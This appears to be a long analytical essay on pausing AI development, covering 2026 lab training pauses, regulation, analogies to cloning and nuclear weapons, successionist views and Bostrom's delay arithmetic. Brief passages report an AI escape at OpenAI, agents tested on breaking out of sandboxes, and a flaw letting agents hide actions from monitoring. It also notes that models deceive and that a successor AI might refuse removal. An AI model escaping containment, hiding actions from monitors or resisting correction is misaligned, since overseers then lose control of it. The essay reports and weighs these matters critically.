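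In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that the first reason applies only to a pause that China doesn't join. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party took part.

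Sutton, too, should say whether he would oppose a pause that everyone had agreed to. If he would, the difficulty of coordination isn't his real reason for opposing one, and he needs to show that the transition is worth having. If he would welcome it, he disagrees less with the letters he criticises.

Someone who believes the transition is inevitable can still object to delaying it, though the loss may be small by the standards of those who value the distant future most. Suppose a machine civilisation will last until a fixed date a million years from now, and each year of it is equally valuable. A ten-year delay would remove one part in 100,000 of the total value, so it would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of a good outcome by more than a thousandth of a percentage point. This calculation leaves out a different and more pressing objection, which is that AI might have saved people who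 would die during those ten years.

Restriction could also make the transition worse, because careless developers might build the successors if only the careful ones slowed down. This is a better objection than the claim that the transition is inevitable, and Amodei's worry about authoritarian states is one version of it. But its strength depends on who has to comply, so it is a strong objection to a pause by one company and a much weaker one to a pause by all of them.

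### The pauses of 2026

The events of 2026 provide some evidence about whether people can slow AI down. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. This stage of training rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and the pause covered training meant for models OpenAI planned to release. The company also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. On 31 August Anthropic wrote that it had suspended some of its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

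In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the mood that month to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. He admitted the comparison was imperfect, since the companies had no formal agreement.

OpenAI stopped again in September, after the escape mentioned earlier, this time halting training and evaluation of its most capable models. The halt lasted 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Though short, it changed how OpenAI builds its systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, cut off internet access and resumed training on 1 October. The agents also found a serious flaw in Brotli,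 a data compression tool that much other software relies on.

Whether it changed enough is less clear. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

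Anthropic's six-week delay, from November to January, is the longest of these pauses with a published length. Amodei says it will give the company time to improve its model's alignment and to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) from theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees are following them.

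Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is much more skeptical. It points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run or will see the run begin. The company had already told investors in October that it was delaying a new model by more than a month. It released other new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares went on sale. The writer believes Anthropic did move something, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. But Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough for training to begin.

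The delay also looks small given how fast Anthropic is progressing. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If Anthropic did nothing for six weeks and kept up that speed for the other 46, it would still make about 92 weeks' worth of progress at the old rate within a year. In fact, it has continued with smaller experiments. Its shares rose almost 16 per cent on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't prove that investors liked the delay, but they don't seem to have been very worried by it.

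These pauses show that a company can stop for a few weeks without waiting for its rivals, but not that anyone can stop the transition. Both of OpenAI's pauses ended within weeks, which is evidence against the fear that a short pause will become permanent. An earlier pause in biology was also temporary. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different species. After a conference at Asilomar in California the following year, they replaced the moratorium with safety rules, and by 1982 diabetics could buy human insulin made by bacteria. Anthropic's delay will be a further test, since the company says it will extend it if it isn't satisfied by January.

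### "An extra year or two"

In September Amodei asked for a much longer delay than any company has yet accepted. He wrote that "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to improve alignment. Six weeks is between 6 and 12 per cent of that. He also said that what he calls "pacing the frontier" doesn't mean halting training or technical progress.

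Amodei says he saw little point in a slowdown in 2023 because nobody could have used the extra time. He compares studying the dangers of AI on the models of that period to learning human psychology from bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can now study these dangers. If he is right, the value of a delay depends a great deal on when it happens, and an early pause might have wasted time that researchers could use well in a later one. It also implies that his proposal uses delay as a means of altering the transition.

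A promising sign for cooperation in 2026 was a report, listed by The AI Daily Brief, that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, the July letter in which their employees asked for tools to slow AI research. But days earlier, nearly every large technology company except Anthropic had signed another letter asking the US government to protect open-source AI. Open models would be especially hard to control for a government that wanted to be able to slow AI down, because once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them and the copies can't be recalled.

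After Amodei's September essay, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). Elon Musk said Amodei was right. Anthropic has since begun working with independent evaluators. However, thezvi complains that the laboratories have not given them everything an employee would see, partly to protect their intellectual property.

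Governments were less enthusiastic. Alberto reports that US President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Later that month the two countries agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. This is far short of a joint pause, but it shows that some coordination between them is possible.

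On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, and none of these measures limits how fast a company may train new models. By early December Congress had passed nothing stronger, although Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence. Public alarm may yet lead to stronger measures. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports more than 110 million views on X for a post by a researcher who resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives".

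Anthropic and OpenAI now disagree about who should set the limits. Amodei wants a law, while OpenAI wants the laboratories to agree on standards, based largely on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to companies that exceeded it. Perplexity is also difficult to compare between laboratories, and it does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stay under the limit while its models became much more capable.

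Since 2 August 2026 the European Union's AI Act has let the European Commission demand information from companies that make general-purpose AI models, test the models and require a company to withdraw one from the European market. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 27 countries in this treaty-based union disagree about a great deal, and they did not need a single view about how to run the world to create these powers. But the powers mainly concern models that companies offer in Europe. A company could train a more powerful model in the United States, keep it inside the laboratory and use it to develop the next one, which is the kind of progress that worries Amodei most.

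### Cloned humans, edited babies and nuclear weapons

People have held back from powerful technologies before. Scottish scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys, but nobody has credibly shown that they have cloned a human. Dozens of countries forbid it, and most scientists want nothing to do with it. So Sutton can't simply assume that people will always take the obvious next step with a technology.

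Restraint has been less complete with *germline editing*, which makes heritable changes to an embryo's DNA. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Other scientists were appalled, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. His experiment did not lead many others to try the same, although some American start-ups have since raised money to research embryo editing.

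But hardly anyone needs a cloned child. Couples who can't conceive usually have other options, and an army that wanted cloned soldiers would have to wait about twenty years for them to grow up. AI already earns its makers billions, and governments think it could decide wars, so both have a much stronger motive to cheat. A limit on cloning is also clearer, because a doctor either puts a cloned embryo into a womb or does not, whereas an AI model becomes more capable by degrees, and people disagree about how to measure its capability.

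A single violation also matters more with AI than with gene editing. He Jiankui's crime affected a few children and perhaps their descendants. If one laboratory broke a ban and built an uncontrollable superintelligence, everyone else's restraint might make no difference. Preventing the transition forever therefore requires almost perfect compliance, while gaining a few more years to prepare is possible even with some cheating, as long as the cheats make slow progress.

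AI is easier to restrict than cloning in one respect, because inspectors could find the facilities much more easily. Cloning could be done in a small, discreet fertility clinic, but the most advanced AI models need enormous data centres full of specialised chips that very few companies can make. This advantage may shrink if researchers learn to build equally capable systems with much less computing power.

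Nuclear weapons are a better comparison for motive, because governments want them very badly. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but more than sixty years later only nine do. Treaties, inspections, threats and promises of protection helped. So countries can limit the spread of something that offers a huge military advantage, even when they distrust one another. But these efforts worked mainly on countries that didn't yet have the bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union went on to build tens of thousands of warheads. An AI agreement that worked the same way would hold back the laboratories trying to catch up, but not the ones most likely to build superintelligence.

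## Matthew Barnett and Daniel Faggella: whether valuable AI successors would count against delay

Someone who looks forward to a machine civilisation has a reason to object to delay, because every year of waiting is a year of that civilisation lost. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated the loss from delay. His figures are enormous, but he concluded that anyone who wants the greatest total well-being should care far more about safety than about speed.

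Matthew Barnett doubts that this conclusion applies to AI, because machines that replaced humans might build a valuable civilisation of their own. Barnett co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, so he also has a commercial interest in the question. Daniel Faggella, who runs the AI market research firm Emerj, hopes that machines will eventually take over from us but wants global rules on how people build them.

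### What a second of delay costs

Bostrom starts with the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own and has about 10¹³ stars. A very advanced civilisation could surround each star with computers that perform 10⁴² operations a second, and imitating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷. Those computers could run 10³⁸ minds at once. If each mind lives for about a century, every century of delay loses 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ a second. For readers who doubt that a computer can house a person, he also calculates the loss with ten billion biological humans living around each star, which is still more than ten trillion lives a second.

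Bostrom puts reducing existential risk ahead of speed, even though this looks like an argument for the greatest possible haste. He compares the loss from arriving late with the loss from never arriving. Galaxies last for billions of years, and one percent of a single billion years is ten million years. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than 10 million years, far longer than any delay people could realistically cause. He tells utilitarians that reducing this risk should be their first, second, third and fourth priority.

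The example of a million-year civilisation in the previous section relied on the same reasoning, and a longer future makes a delay matter even less. Nor does the reasoning require happiness to be the only good. It works equally well for someone who values friendship, character or art, provided that she thinks twice as many good lives are roughly twice as good and doesn't care much less about the future because it is far away. (People who think we have duties only to those alive now, or who will exist anyway, need a different calculation.)

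By "waste" in the paper's title, Bostrom meant what humanity loses by being slow. Later writers mostly use the phrase "astronomical waste" for what humanity would lose by failing, according to the reference entry *Astronomical waste*. As a result, the paper has become a standard reason for accepting delay, although it is about the losses from delay.

It gives no support to a permanent ban, though, because a pause that never ended could itself be an existential catastrophe.

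### Barnett's objection

According to Barnett, the usual argument for delaying AI is that even a small reduction in existential risk is worth more than reaching the future sooner, and that slowing AI down would give researchers time to reduce that risk. He accepts this reasoning for an asteroid, which would leave nobody to build a civilisation. But he argues that if AIs wiped out humanity or took power from it, the AIs would still exist. If they went on to settle the galaxy and live well in it, as they might, most of the value in Bostrom's calculation would survive.

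The original paper gives Barnett some support. Bostrom was worried about the end of "Earth-originating intelligent life", which would presumably include machines built on Earth. His largest estimate also consists entirely of minds running on computers.

Barnett infers that people who cite astronomical stakes in favour of delay are relying on a preference for the human species, which utilitarianism does not justify. He adds that a delay would deny people now alive the medicines that AI might discover. He therefore thinks that those who favour delay on these grounds put humanity as a category ahead of living people, much as a nationalist may care more about the nation than about the people in it.

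Barnett calls human extinction "a devastating tragedy" and says he doesn't want AI to replace him or anyone else by force. He argues that the tragedy would consist of eight billion deaths, not the loss of everything valuable that could ever happen. He also agrees that delay is rational for someone who thinks AI will very probably kill everyone. His view is very different from the remark Musk attributes to Page, that the end of humanity would be fine if AI survived.

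Barnett is right that nobody can assume a future without humans is worthless, and that some people want humans to continue regardless of total well-being. *Why I am not a successionist* openly takes this view. It compares our evolution from apes with a story in which chimps raise llamas for meat, the llamas become clever and morally good, and they peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. The writer would rather see our actual descendants spread through space, even if they did so more slowly and produced less total well-being. This is the preference Barnett describes, but it comes from valuing something the utilitarian total leaves out, not from miscalculating that total.

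Barnett questions the preference for human successors by pointing out that every generation dies and another replaces it. He asks why, if we accept that, it is so much worse for the next generation to be artificial. One answer is that our children inherit our genes and grow up in our culture, so they are likely to care about much of what we care about. Barnett replies that AIs will learn from human writing too. Hanson relies on the same connection, but human writing also records our cruelty, which AIs could learn as well.

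A simpler answer is that children usually inherit the world gradually, as their parents die of old age. If a generation killed its parents to inherit sooner, nobody would call this ordinary generational change. Barnett accepts that such killing would be terrible for its victims, so the comparison supports his view only for a replacement that is slow and harms nobody, like the one Shiller imagines.

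Barnett also offers a thought experiment about two futures. In one, everyone alive gets another hundred years in a utopia and then dies painlessly, after which conscious aliens settle the earth. In the other, everyone gets two hellish years and a painful death, after which a new set of biological humans takes over. Barnett suspects that most people would choose the first, and he is surely right. But that choice also gives them 98 more years of life, in a utopia. To find out whether they care about the species, he would have to offer them the same lives in both futures and change only who comes afterwards. It would not be surprising if most people then chose humans.

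### A worked example

The disagreement is easier to assess with numbers. The following example is illustrative, and none of its figures is a forecast.

Let a future that humans lead be worth 1. Let p be the chance that AIs replace humans, and let v be the value of the AI future as a share of the human-led one. The expected value of the future is then

(1 − p) + pv

Suppose that a delay lowers the chance of replacement by D. It may also raise the value of the AI future by e, because people use the time to build better successors. The expected value becomes

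(1 − p + D) + (p − D)(v + e)

Subtracting the first expression from the second gives the gain from delay:

D(1 − v) + (p − D)e

The first part of the gain comes from cases in which the delay keeps humans in charge, and the second from cases in which AIs still replace humans but turn out better than they would have without the delay.

If the AI future would be worth nothing, v is 0. With D = 0.01 and e = 0, the gain is then 0.01, or one percentage point, which on Bostrom's ratio is worth a delay of ten million years. If Barnett is almost completely right and the AI future would be 99 per cent as good as the human one, the gain falls to 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, which is still worth a delay of 100,000 years.

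Other values of v give these results, again with D = 0.01 and e = 0:

| Value of the AI future (v) | Gain from delay | Equivalent in years |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (as bad as the human future is good) | 0.02 | 20 million gained |
| 0 | 0.01 | 10 million gained |
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 5 million gained |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 100,000 gained |
| 1 | 0 | none |
| 1.01 | −0.0001 | 100,000 lost |
| 2 | −0.01 | 10 million lost |

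A ten-year delay gives up one part in a hundred million of a billion-year future. If it lowers the risk of replacement by one percentage point, it is worthwhile unless the AI future would be better than the human one, or worse by less than one part in a million. Barnett's observation that civilisation would continue isn't enough to show this. He would need to estimate the value of an AI future more precisely than anyone can forecast next year's economy.

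If v is greater than 1, the first part of the gain becomes a loss, because delay sometimes leaves humans in charge of a future that machines would have made better. This is the successionist's position, the only one in the table on which keeping humans in charge is a mistake. But the second part can still outweigh the first. Take v = 1.01 again, with a 20 per cent chance of replacement, and suppose the delay makes the AI future better by a thousandth of the value of the human one. The second part is 0.19 × 0.001 = 0.00019. Subtracting the loss of 0.0001 leaves a gain worth 90,000 years, so on these numbers even someone who prefers the machines should want the delay.

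Delay may also fail to reduce risk. If D is 0, the gain is pe, which depends entirely on whether people use the time to make better successors. If they don't, as in a pause during which researchers merely waited, e is also 0 and ten years are lost for no gain. D could even be negative if only the careful laboratories slowed down and the careless ones overtook them.

An accelerationist can use the same arithmetic to argue against a pause, because the pause might become permanent. If humans who never built advanced AI would achieve almost nothing by cosmic standards, then in the example with v = 0.99, a one-in-10,000 chance that the delay would last forever cancels the whole gain. This is a good reason to give any pause an end date or clear conditions for ending it. The short pauses of 2026 did end, but they are weak evidence that a treaty with its own inspectors and ministries would end too.

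The near-term benefits of AI are harder to fit into the formula. Barnett estimates that about 680 million people would die during a ten-year pause, and that medicine developed with AI could have saved them. But to a total utilitarian who accepts even the smaller of Bostrom's two estimates, those deaths are equivalent to less than a ten-thousandth of a second of delay. Adding them to the formula makes a negligible difference unless the other terms cancel out almost exactly.

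So Barnett can make the near-term benefits decisive either by saying that the long-term effects do cancel out or by giving extra weight to people who already exist. He does some of both. He describes himself as partial to his family, his friends and other people now alive, and impartial only about those who don't yet exist. This view is respectable, and probably closer to what most people think than utilitarianism is, but it means his own case for speed also rests partly on a preference that isn't utilitarian.

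### How much an AI future might be worth

Barnett thinks the long-term effects cancel out because an AI civilisation might be much better or much worse than a human one, and we have too little evidence to assume either. If the possibilities average out at v = 1, keeping humans in charge gains nothing, and the decision about delay should depend on the lives that AI could save soon.

Uncertainty about v is a reason to wait, however, if waiting might resolve it. Suppose that v is equally likely to be 0 or 2. Choosing today between human and machine leadership would give an expected value of 1 either way. If people could find out v first, they would keep humans in charge when it was 0 and hand over to machines when it was 2, for an average of 1.5. On Bostrom's ratio, that gain of 0.5 is worth a delay of 500 million years. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of settling the question would be worth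 a delay of 500,000 years. This assumes that people could still choose once they knew the answer, which they couldn't if machines had already taken over.

The evidence is also not quite as balanced as Barnett suggests. He thinks that having a mind depends on what a system does rather than what it is made of, and that satisfied preferences have value. On those assumptions, most capable AI agents would probably matter morally. But the trivial program whose only preference is that a few stars exist has satisfied preferences too. The machine that AI researchers often discuss, which turns everything it can reach into paperclips, might satisfy its preferences across a whole galaxy, and hardly anyone would call the result a flourishing civilisation. Barnett expects economic pressure to make AIs complex and rather like people. He may be right about AIs that companies sell, because customers prefer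 agreeable ones, but that pressure would no longer apply to an AI that had replaced its customers.

It matters both whether the machines could suffer and whether they would make good rulers. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor* discusses an argument that an AI may be a moral patient without having the kind of preferences that would make it a good successor. A tyrant can feel pain like anyone else, and it would be wrong to torture him, but his capacity for pain doesn't qualify him to govern. The argument also treats children as a poor model for AIs and suggests that powerful corporations, largely indifferent to people in general, may be a better one.

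There are respectable arguments on the other side. Barnett's v is a comparison between an AI future and a human-led one, and the human-led one might be bad. For example, humans could fill the galaxy with factory farms or dictatorships. Forethought, a research organisation, argues that a handover to AIs that pursue what is good only has to be better than the likely alternative, which may fall far short of what is possible. It adds that human values will also change a great deal over long periods, so producing a future we would find strange is not a disadvantage specific to AI. It also suggests a bargain in which present human values govern our own region of space while distant regions are used to produce as much value as possible.

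This argument supports a high v only for AIs that pursue the good, and it doesn't show that the AIs companies are now racing to build will do so. If anything, it makes the second part of the formula more important. Forethought's *Better Futures* compares the chance that civilisation survives with how good its future would be if it did. Suppose survival is 99 per cent likely but the future would achieve only 1 per cent of its possible value. Making survival certain would improve the expected result by about a hundredth, while raising the value from 1 per cent to 2 per cent would double it. Someone who believes that AIs will inherit the universe should therefore care a great deal about which AIs they are.

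### Faggella's worthy successor

Faggella does care about this. He calls the AI he hopes for a *worthy successor*, and he has recorded at least thirty episodes of a series about it for his podcast, The Trajectory. The series is about posthuman minds that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity", according to The Trajectory's piece titled *Richard Ngo*.

Faggella's criteria for a worthy successor follow from what he values in people. In *The International Governance of AI*, he says humans are morally valuable because of our rich consciousness and ability to understand and create. A worthy successor would have these qualities to a far greater degree. He hopes such minds could survive where we can't, spread through the galaxy and learn billions of times more about the universe than we ever will. If the cosmos has a purpose, he thinks they are much more likely than we are to find it.

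Consciousness is the most important of these criteria, and including it makes Faggella's view much more coherent than Page's. Some of his guests also emphasise it. The title of The Trajectory's *Martin Rees* attributes to the British astronomer the view that "we should step aside" if machines are conscious. But consciousness can't be enough on its own. Pigs are almost certainly conscious, and nobody thinks we should put them in charge of the world. A conscious machine might also be miserable or cruel.

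Humans could step aside without dying. One opportunity Faggella sees in advanced technology is that humans might keep their minds going for a long time in "expansive and blissful worlds". In *After AGI with Dan Faggella*, Koetsier interviewed him about this kind of bliss in advanced simulations. In the long run, though, Faggella expects humanity to go extinct or become the distant ancestor of something else, as he says happens to every species.

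He expects this more calmly than most people do, but he does not conclude that everyone should build AI as fast as possible. In the same essay he warns that an arms race will happen by default, and that a war between countries with such powerful AI could wipe out humanity. "We unite or we fight," he writes. He proposes a global body with two main jobs, steering and transparency. For steering, it would keep an up-to-date map of possible futures and decide, with support from the public and national leaders, which to aim for. For transparency, it would set standards for lawful development and detect and deter stockpiling, aggression and "foolhardy development". He thinks this would have to be vastly more complex than nuclear non-proliferation agreements.

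The plan works backwards from very distant goals. People would first agree on the future they ultimately want, then on good and bad outcomes for the next one or two centuries, then for the next 20 to 60 years. Finally, they would choose policies for today and decide what each country and company should do.

Faggella says that humanity may be able to slow this evolution but can't stop it, and that the best it can do is guide it. He doesn't make a slowdown central to his plan or suggest how long one should last. But rules against foolhardy development would slow reckless developers, and a body that needed worldwide support before choosing a direction would not move fast. He predicted that super-powerful AI would arrive between about 2040 and 2060. If it comes sooner, the world will have much less time for his five steps than he thought.

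He admits that agreement on a preferred future is "probably impossible", that technology moves faster than any bureaucracy, and that a world government might come about only through a war. He also raises the possibility that uncontrolled competition, and the conflict that followed, might produce a more capable AI, better able to survive and spread, which ought to trouble any successionist who wants peace. He answers that nobody can tell which path would lead to more suffering.

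Faggella also says we should admit that there is no universal right answer about values, but calling a successor *worthy* seems to require one, and his essay does not resolve this conflict. He may mean only that most people would approve of the successor, since he wants the public to have a say. In that case the successor would need the public's approval, which the public could refuse, and he gives it no reason to think that refusing would be wrong.

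Barnett and Faggella share an interest in valuable machines, but they disagree about restricting AI development. Barnett opposes a pause, although he doesn't want AI to replace anyone by force. Faggella looks forward to a world that humans no longer lead, but he wants international controls on the transition.

### The symposium in New York

In September 2025 Faggella held an invitation-only symposium on worthy successors at the New York Academy of Sciences. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that the attendees included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that help shape US AI policy. The organisers admitted the reporter on condition that she name only the keynote speakers.

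Faggella told the audience that humans are a torch carrying the flame of consciousness, which may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that they may not be the best torch for it. If AI could carry the flame further and produce kinds of bliss we can't imagine, he asked, shouldn't we let it? The audience applauded loudly. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, disagreed. He wanted AI to be a tool that helps humans flourish. Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with Carson.

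Afterwards Faggella and a couple of dozen guests went for drinks on a hotel balcony overlooking Manhattan. A biologist there hoped to merge humans with AI and then let it direct its own evolution and ours, though he expected only a select group of people to survive. A researcher from one of the large AI companies said it would be all right if no humans survived, because AI has learned from human text and so the human spirit would live on. But a library also preserves human text, and few people would feel consoled if libraries were all that was left of us. The flame metaphor has the same problem if our successors lack what the flame represents.

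Vox describes successionism as a growing and highly influential movement. The symposium's guest list is some evidence for this, but not conclusive, because attending doesn't commit anyone to the theme, as Carson showed. Vox also cites the investor Marc Andreessen, who called effective accelerationists his "patron saints", and Garry Tan, head of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, who put "e/acc" in his social media profile and invested in Verdon's company. Both men evidently favor acceleration, but this doesn't show that they want machines to replace humanity, since people can invest in faster computers for other reasons.

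Some of the guests hoped to improve humans and keep some version of them going, while others wanted descendants that leave humanity behind. They also disagree with other people whom journalists put in the same movement. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* reports that Sutton has said AIs might "displace us from existence" and that we should not resist, whereas Faggella's plan would require a great deal of resistance, at least to the wrong successors.

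In an interview summarised by Qureshi, the writer Jasmine Sun says that even a small movement could matter if its members build the machines. Very few people have the skill to build the most advanced AI, so their personal beliefs may shape decisions that affect everyone. Sun finds it hard to see how safety policy can advance while prominent people can't agree that humans should stay in control. That is a fair worry about policies designed to keep humans in control forever, but a policy that only makes developers go slowly and check their work doesn't need that agreement.

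### Why a successionist might want strict limits

Competition favors machines that help companies win customers and armies win wars, and such machines don't need to feel anything. In the simulated market described earlier, agents that had to pay for every token stopped working out their sums. If consciousness required extra computation that no customer paid for, competition might eliminate it in the same way, without anyone intending it or even noticing.

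Consciousness may come automatically with intelligence. But then the race would produce conscious beings regardless of how they felt. Farmers competing to sell cheap meat have bred chickens that grow so fast that many have trouble walking. There are billions of these chickens, and they are presumably conscious, but competition has not given them good lives. A successionist who values bliss should be alarmed by the prospect of a galaxy shaped by similar competition.

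Faggella's podcast has covered a similar worry about competition. In *Aza Raskin*, part of The Trajectory's separate series on governance, Raskin, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, argues that technologies which give people new power set off races to exploit it, and that these races tend to end badly unless people coordinate. Raskin isn't arguing for a successor, but someone who is could agree with him.

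People probably could not correct a bad choice of successor, either. A company can withdraw a faulty model today because humans run the data centres and power stations. Once a successor ran them, people could remove it only if it let them. A wise and kind successor might agree to step down if people showed it that something better was possible. A worthless or cruel one, which people would most need to replace, would be much less likely to agree.

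This makes checking extremely valuable to a successionist. Suppose the first successor would be as good as a human-led civilisation, except for a one-in-a-million chance that it secretly feels nothing and its future is worthless. On Bostrom's ratio, a one-in-a-million chance of losing everything is as bad as a delay of 1,000 years. A ten-year delay for research that reliably caught the mistake would therefore prevent an expected loss a hundred times as large as the loss from the delay. The real chance is surely much higher, given how little anyone knows about consciousness in machines.

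People who reject successionism have some reason to want the same research. *Why I am not a successionist* opposes replacing humans with AI, but allows that if human extinction were nearly inevitable, it would be worth trying to build a worthy successor. Such a successor would be a fallback rather than the goal it is for Faggella, but both positions give a reason to find out whether it would be conscious.

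They would disagree about when to stop checking. A successionist could support audits, enforced waiting periods and a ban on letting AI take control before people understood it, but not the limits proposed in *Keep the Future Human*, which permanently rule out a successor. No test for machine consciousness is generally accepted, and perhaps none ever will be. If she insists on certainty, her temporary limits will become permanent too, so she has to say how much doubt she would accept before letting AI take control.

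## Nick Bostrom's 2026 paper: what delay costs people now alive

Someone who thinks machine successors would be worth nothing can still object to slowing AI down, because people are dying of illnesses that superintelligence might cure. Marc Andreessen, the investor who praised effective accelerationists, made a crude version of this argument in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in 2023. He wrote that any slowdown in AI would lead to deaths, and he called deaths that a blocked AI could have prevented "a form of murder". He gave no estimate of these deaths in the manifesto. He also did not weigh them against the deaths AI might cause, because he dismissed worry about existential risk as part of a campaign against technology.

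In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when people should launch superintelligence if the only thing that counts is how long and how well those already alive will live. Philosophers call this a *person-affecting* view. It gives no weight to future human generations or to a machine civilisation that replaced humanity, however happy that civilisation was. Bostrom doesn't claim that this is the right way to decide. His earlier paper "Astronomical Waste" counted everyone who might ever live and favoured safety over speed.

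Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. Other writers have compared building it to playing Russian roulette, but Bostrom thinks that comparison is misleading because nobody is safe now, with about 170,000 people dying every day.

### The simplest calculation

Bostrom first supposes that people must launch superintelligence now or never. Without superintelligence, he estimates that the average person has 40 years left to live. He gets this figure by subtracting the median age worldwide, a little over 30, from life expectancy at birth, about 73, and rounding.

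Bostrom estimates that the average person would live about another 1,400 years with superintelligence. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have roughly a 0.07 per cent chance of dying in any year. If medicine could keep everyone at that rate permanently, people would live another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400.

Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises average remaining life if

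(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the limit would be 98.6 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, it would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent.

Nobody knows whether superintelligence could stop ageing. *Nick Bostrom Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a forum post about the paper, lists the claim that it could among the assumptions and accepts it as true. In the simple calculation, the limit stays high even if the claim is quite doubtful. Suppose that a successful launch has only a one-in-ten chance of giving people the 1,400 years, and otherwise leaves their lifespans unchanged. The average after a successful launch is then 176 years, and the limit is still 77 per cent. If the chance is one in a hundred, the limit drops to about 25 per cent.

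A bigger weakness is that hardly anyone proposes never building superintelligence. Bostrom points out that even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want an indefinite global ban, seem to favour building it eventually. So he asks how long people should wait.

### How long to wait

In the next model, people die at a constant yearly rate m₀ = 1/40 before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The chance of catastrophe starts at p₀, and safety research reduces it by a fraction g each year. With r = −ln(1 − g), the best time to launch is

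t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or immediately, if that comes out below zero. For example, if the risk is 50 per cent today and falls by a tenth each year, r is 0.105 and t is 9.4 years. By then the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent, and from that point on, Bostrom's model has more to lose from ordinary deaths than to gain from further safety work.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives results for many other cases, including these:

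| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

(For a risk of 95 per cent that falls by 1 per cent a year, the published table also has 14.3 years. The formula gives about 31, so this is probably a slip.)

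Long waits make sense when the risk is high and falls slowly but steadily. If the risk falls fast, researchers soon finish most of the work, and if it hardly falls at all, people gain very little by waiting.

However, the model greatly overestimates deaths during short delays. Its constant rate of 1/40 means that 2.5 per cent of people die every year. The actual figure is about 0.75 per cent (170,000 deaths a day, or 62 million a year), because most people alive today will die decades from now. The difference hardly affects the now-or-never calculation, which depends only on average remaining lifespan, but it matters a great deal for timing. If the risk is 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, using the real death rate lengthens the best delay from eight months to roughly ten years.

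At the real death rate, waiting a year is worthwhile for people now alive if it lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point. A reduction of one percentage point therefore justifies a delay of about 16 months, whereas "Astronomical Waste" said it justified ten million years. About seven million people will die during the six weeks of Anthropic's current delay. Even if superintelligence would have saved all of them, lowering the risk by a tenth of a percentage point would make the delay worthwhile.

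### Impatience and caution

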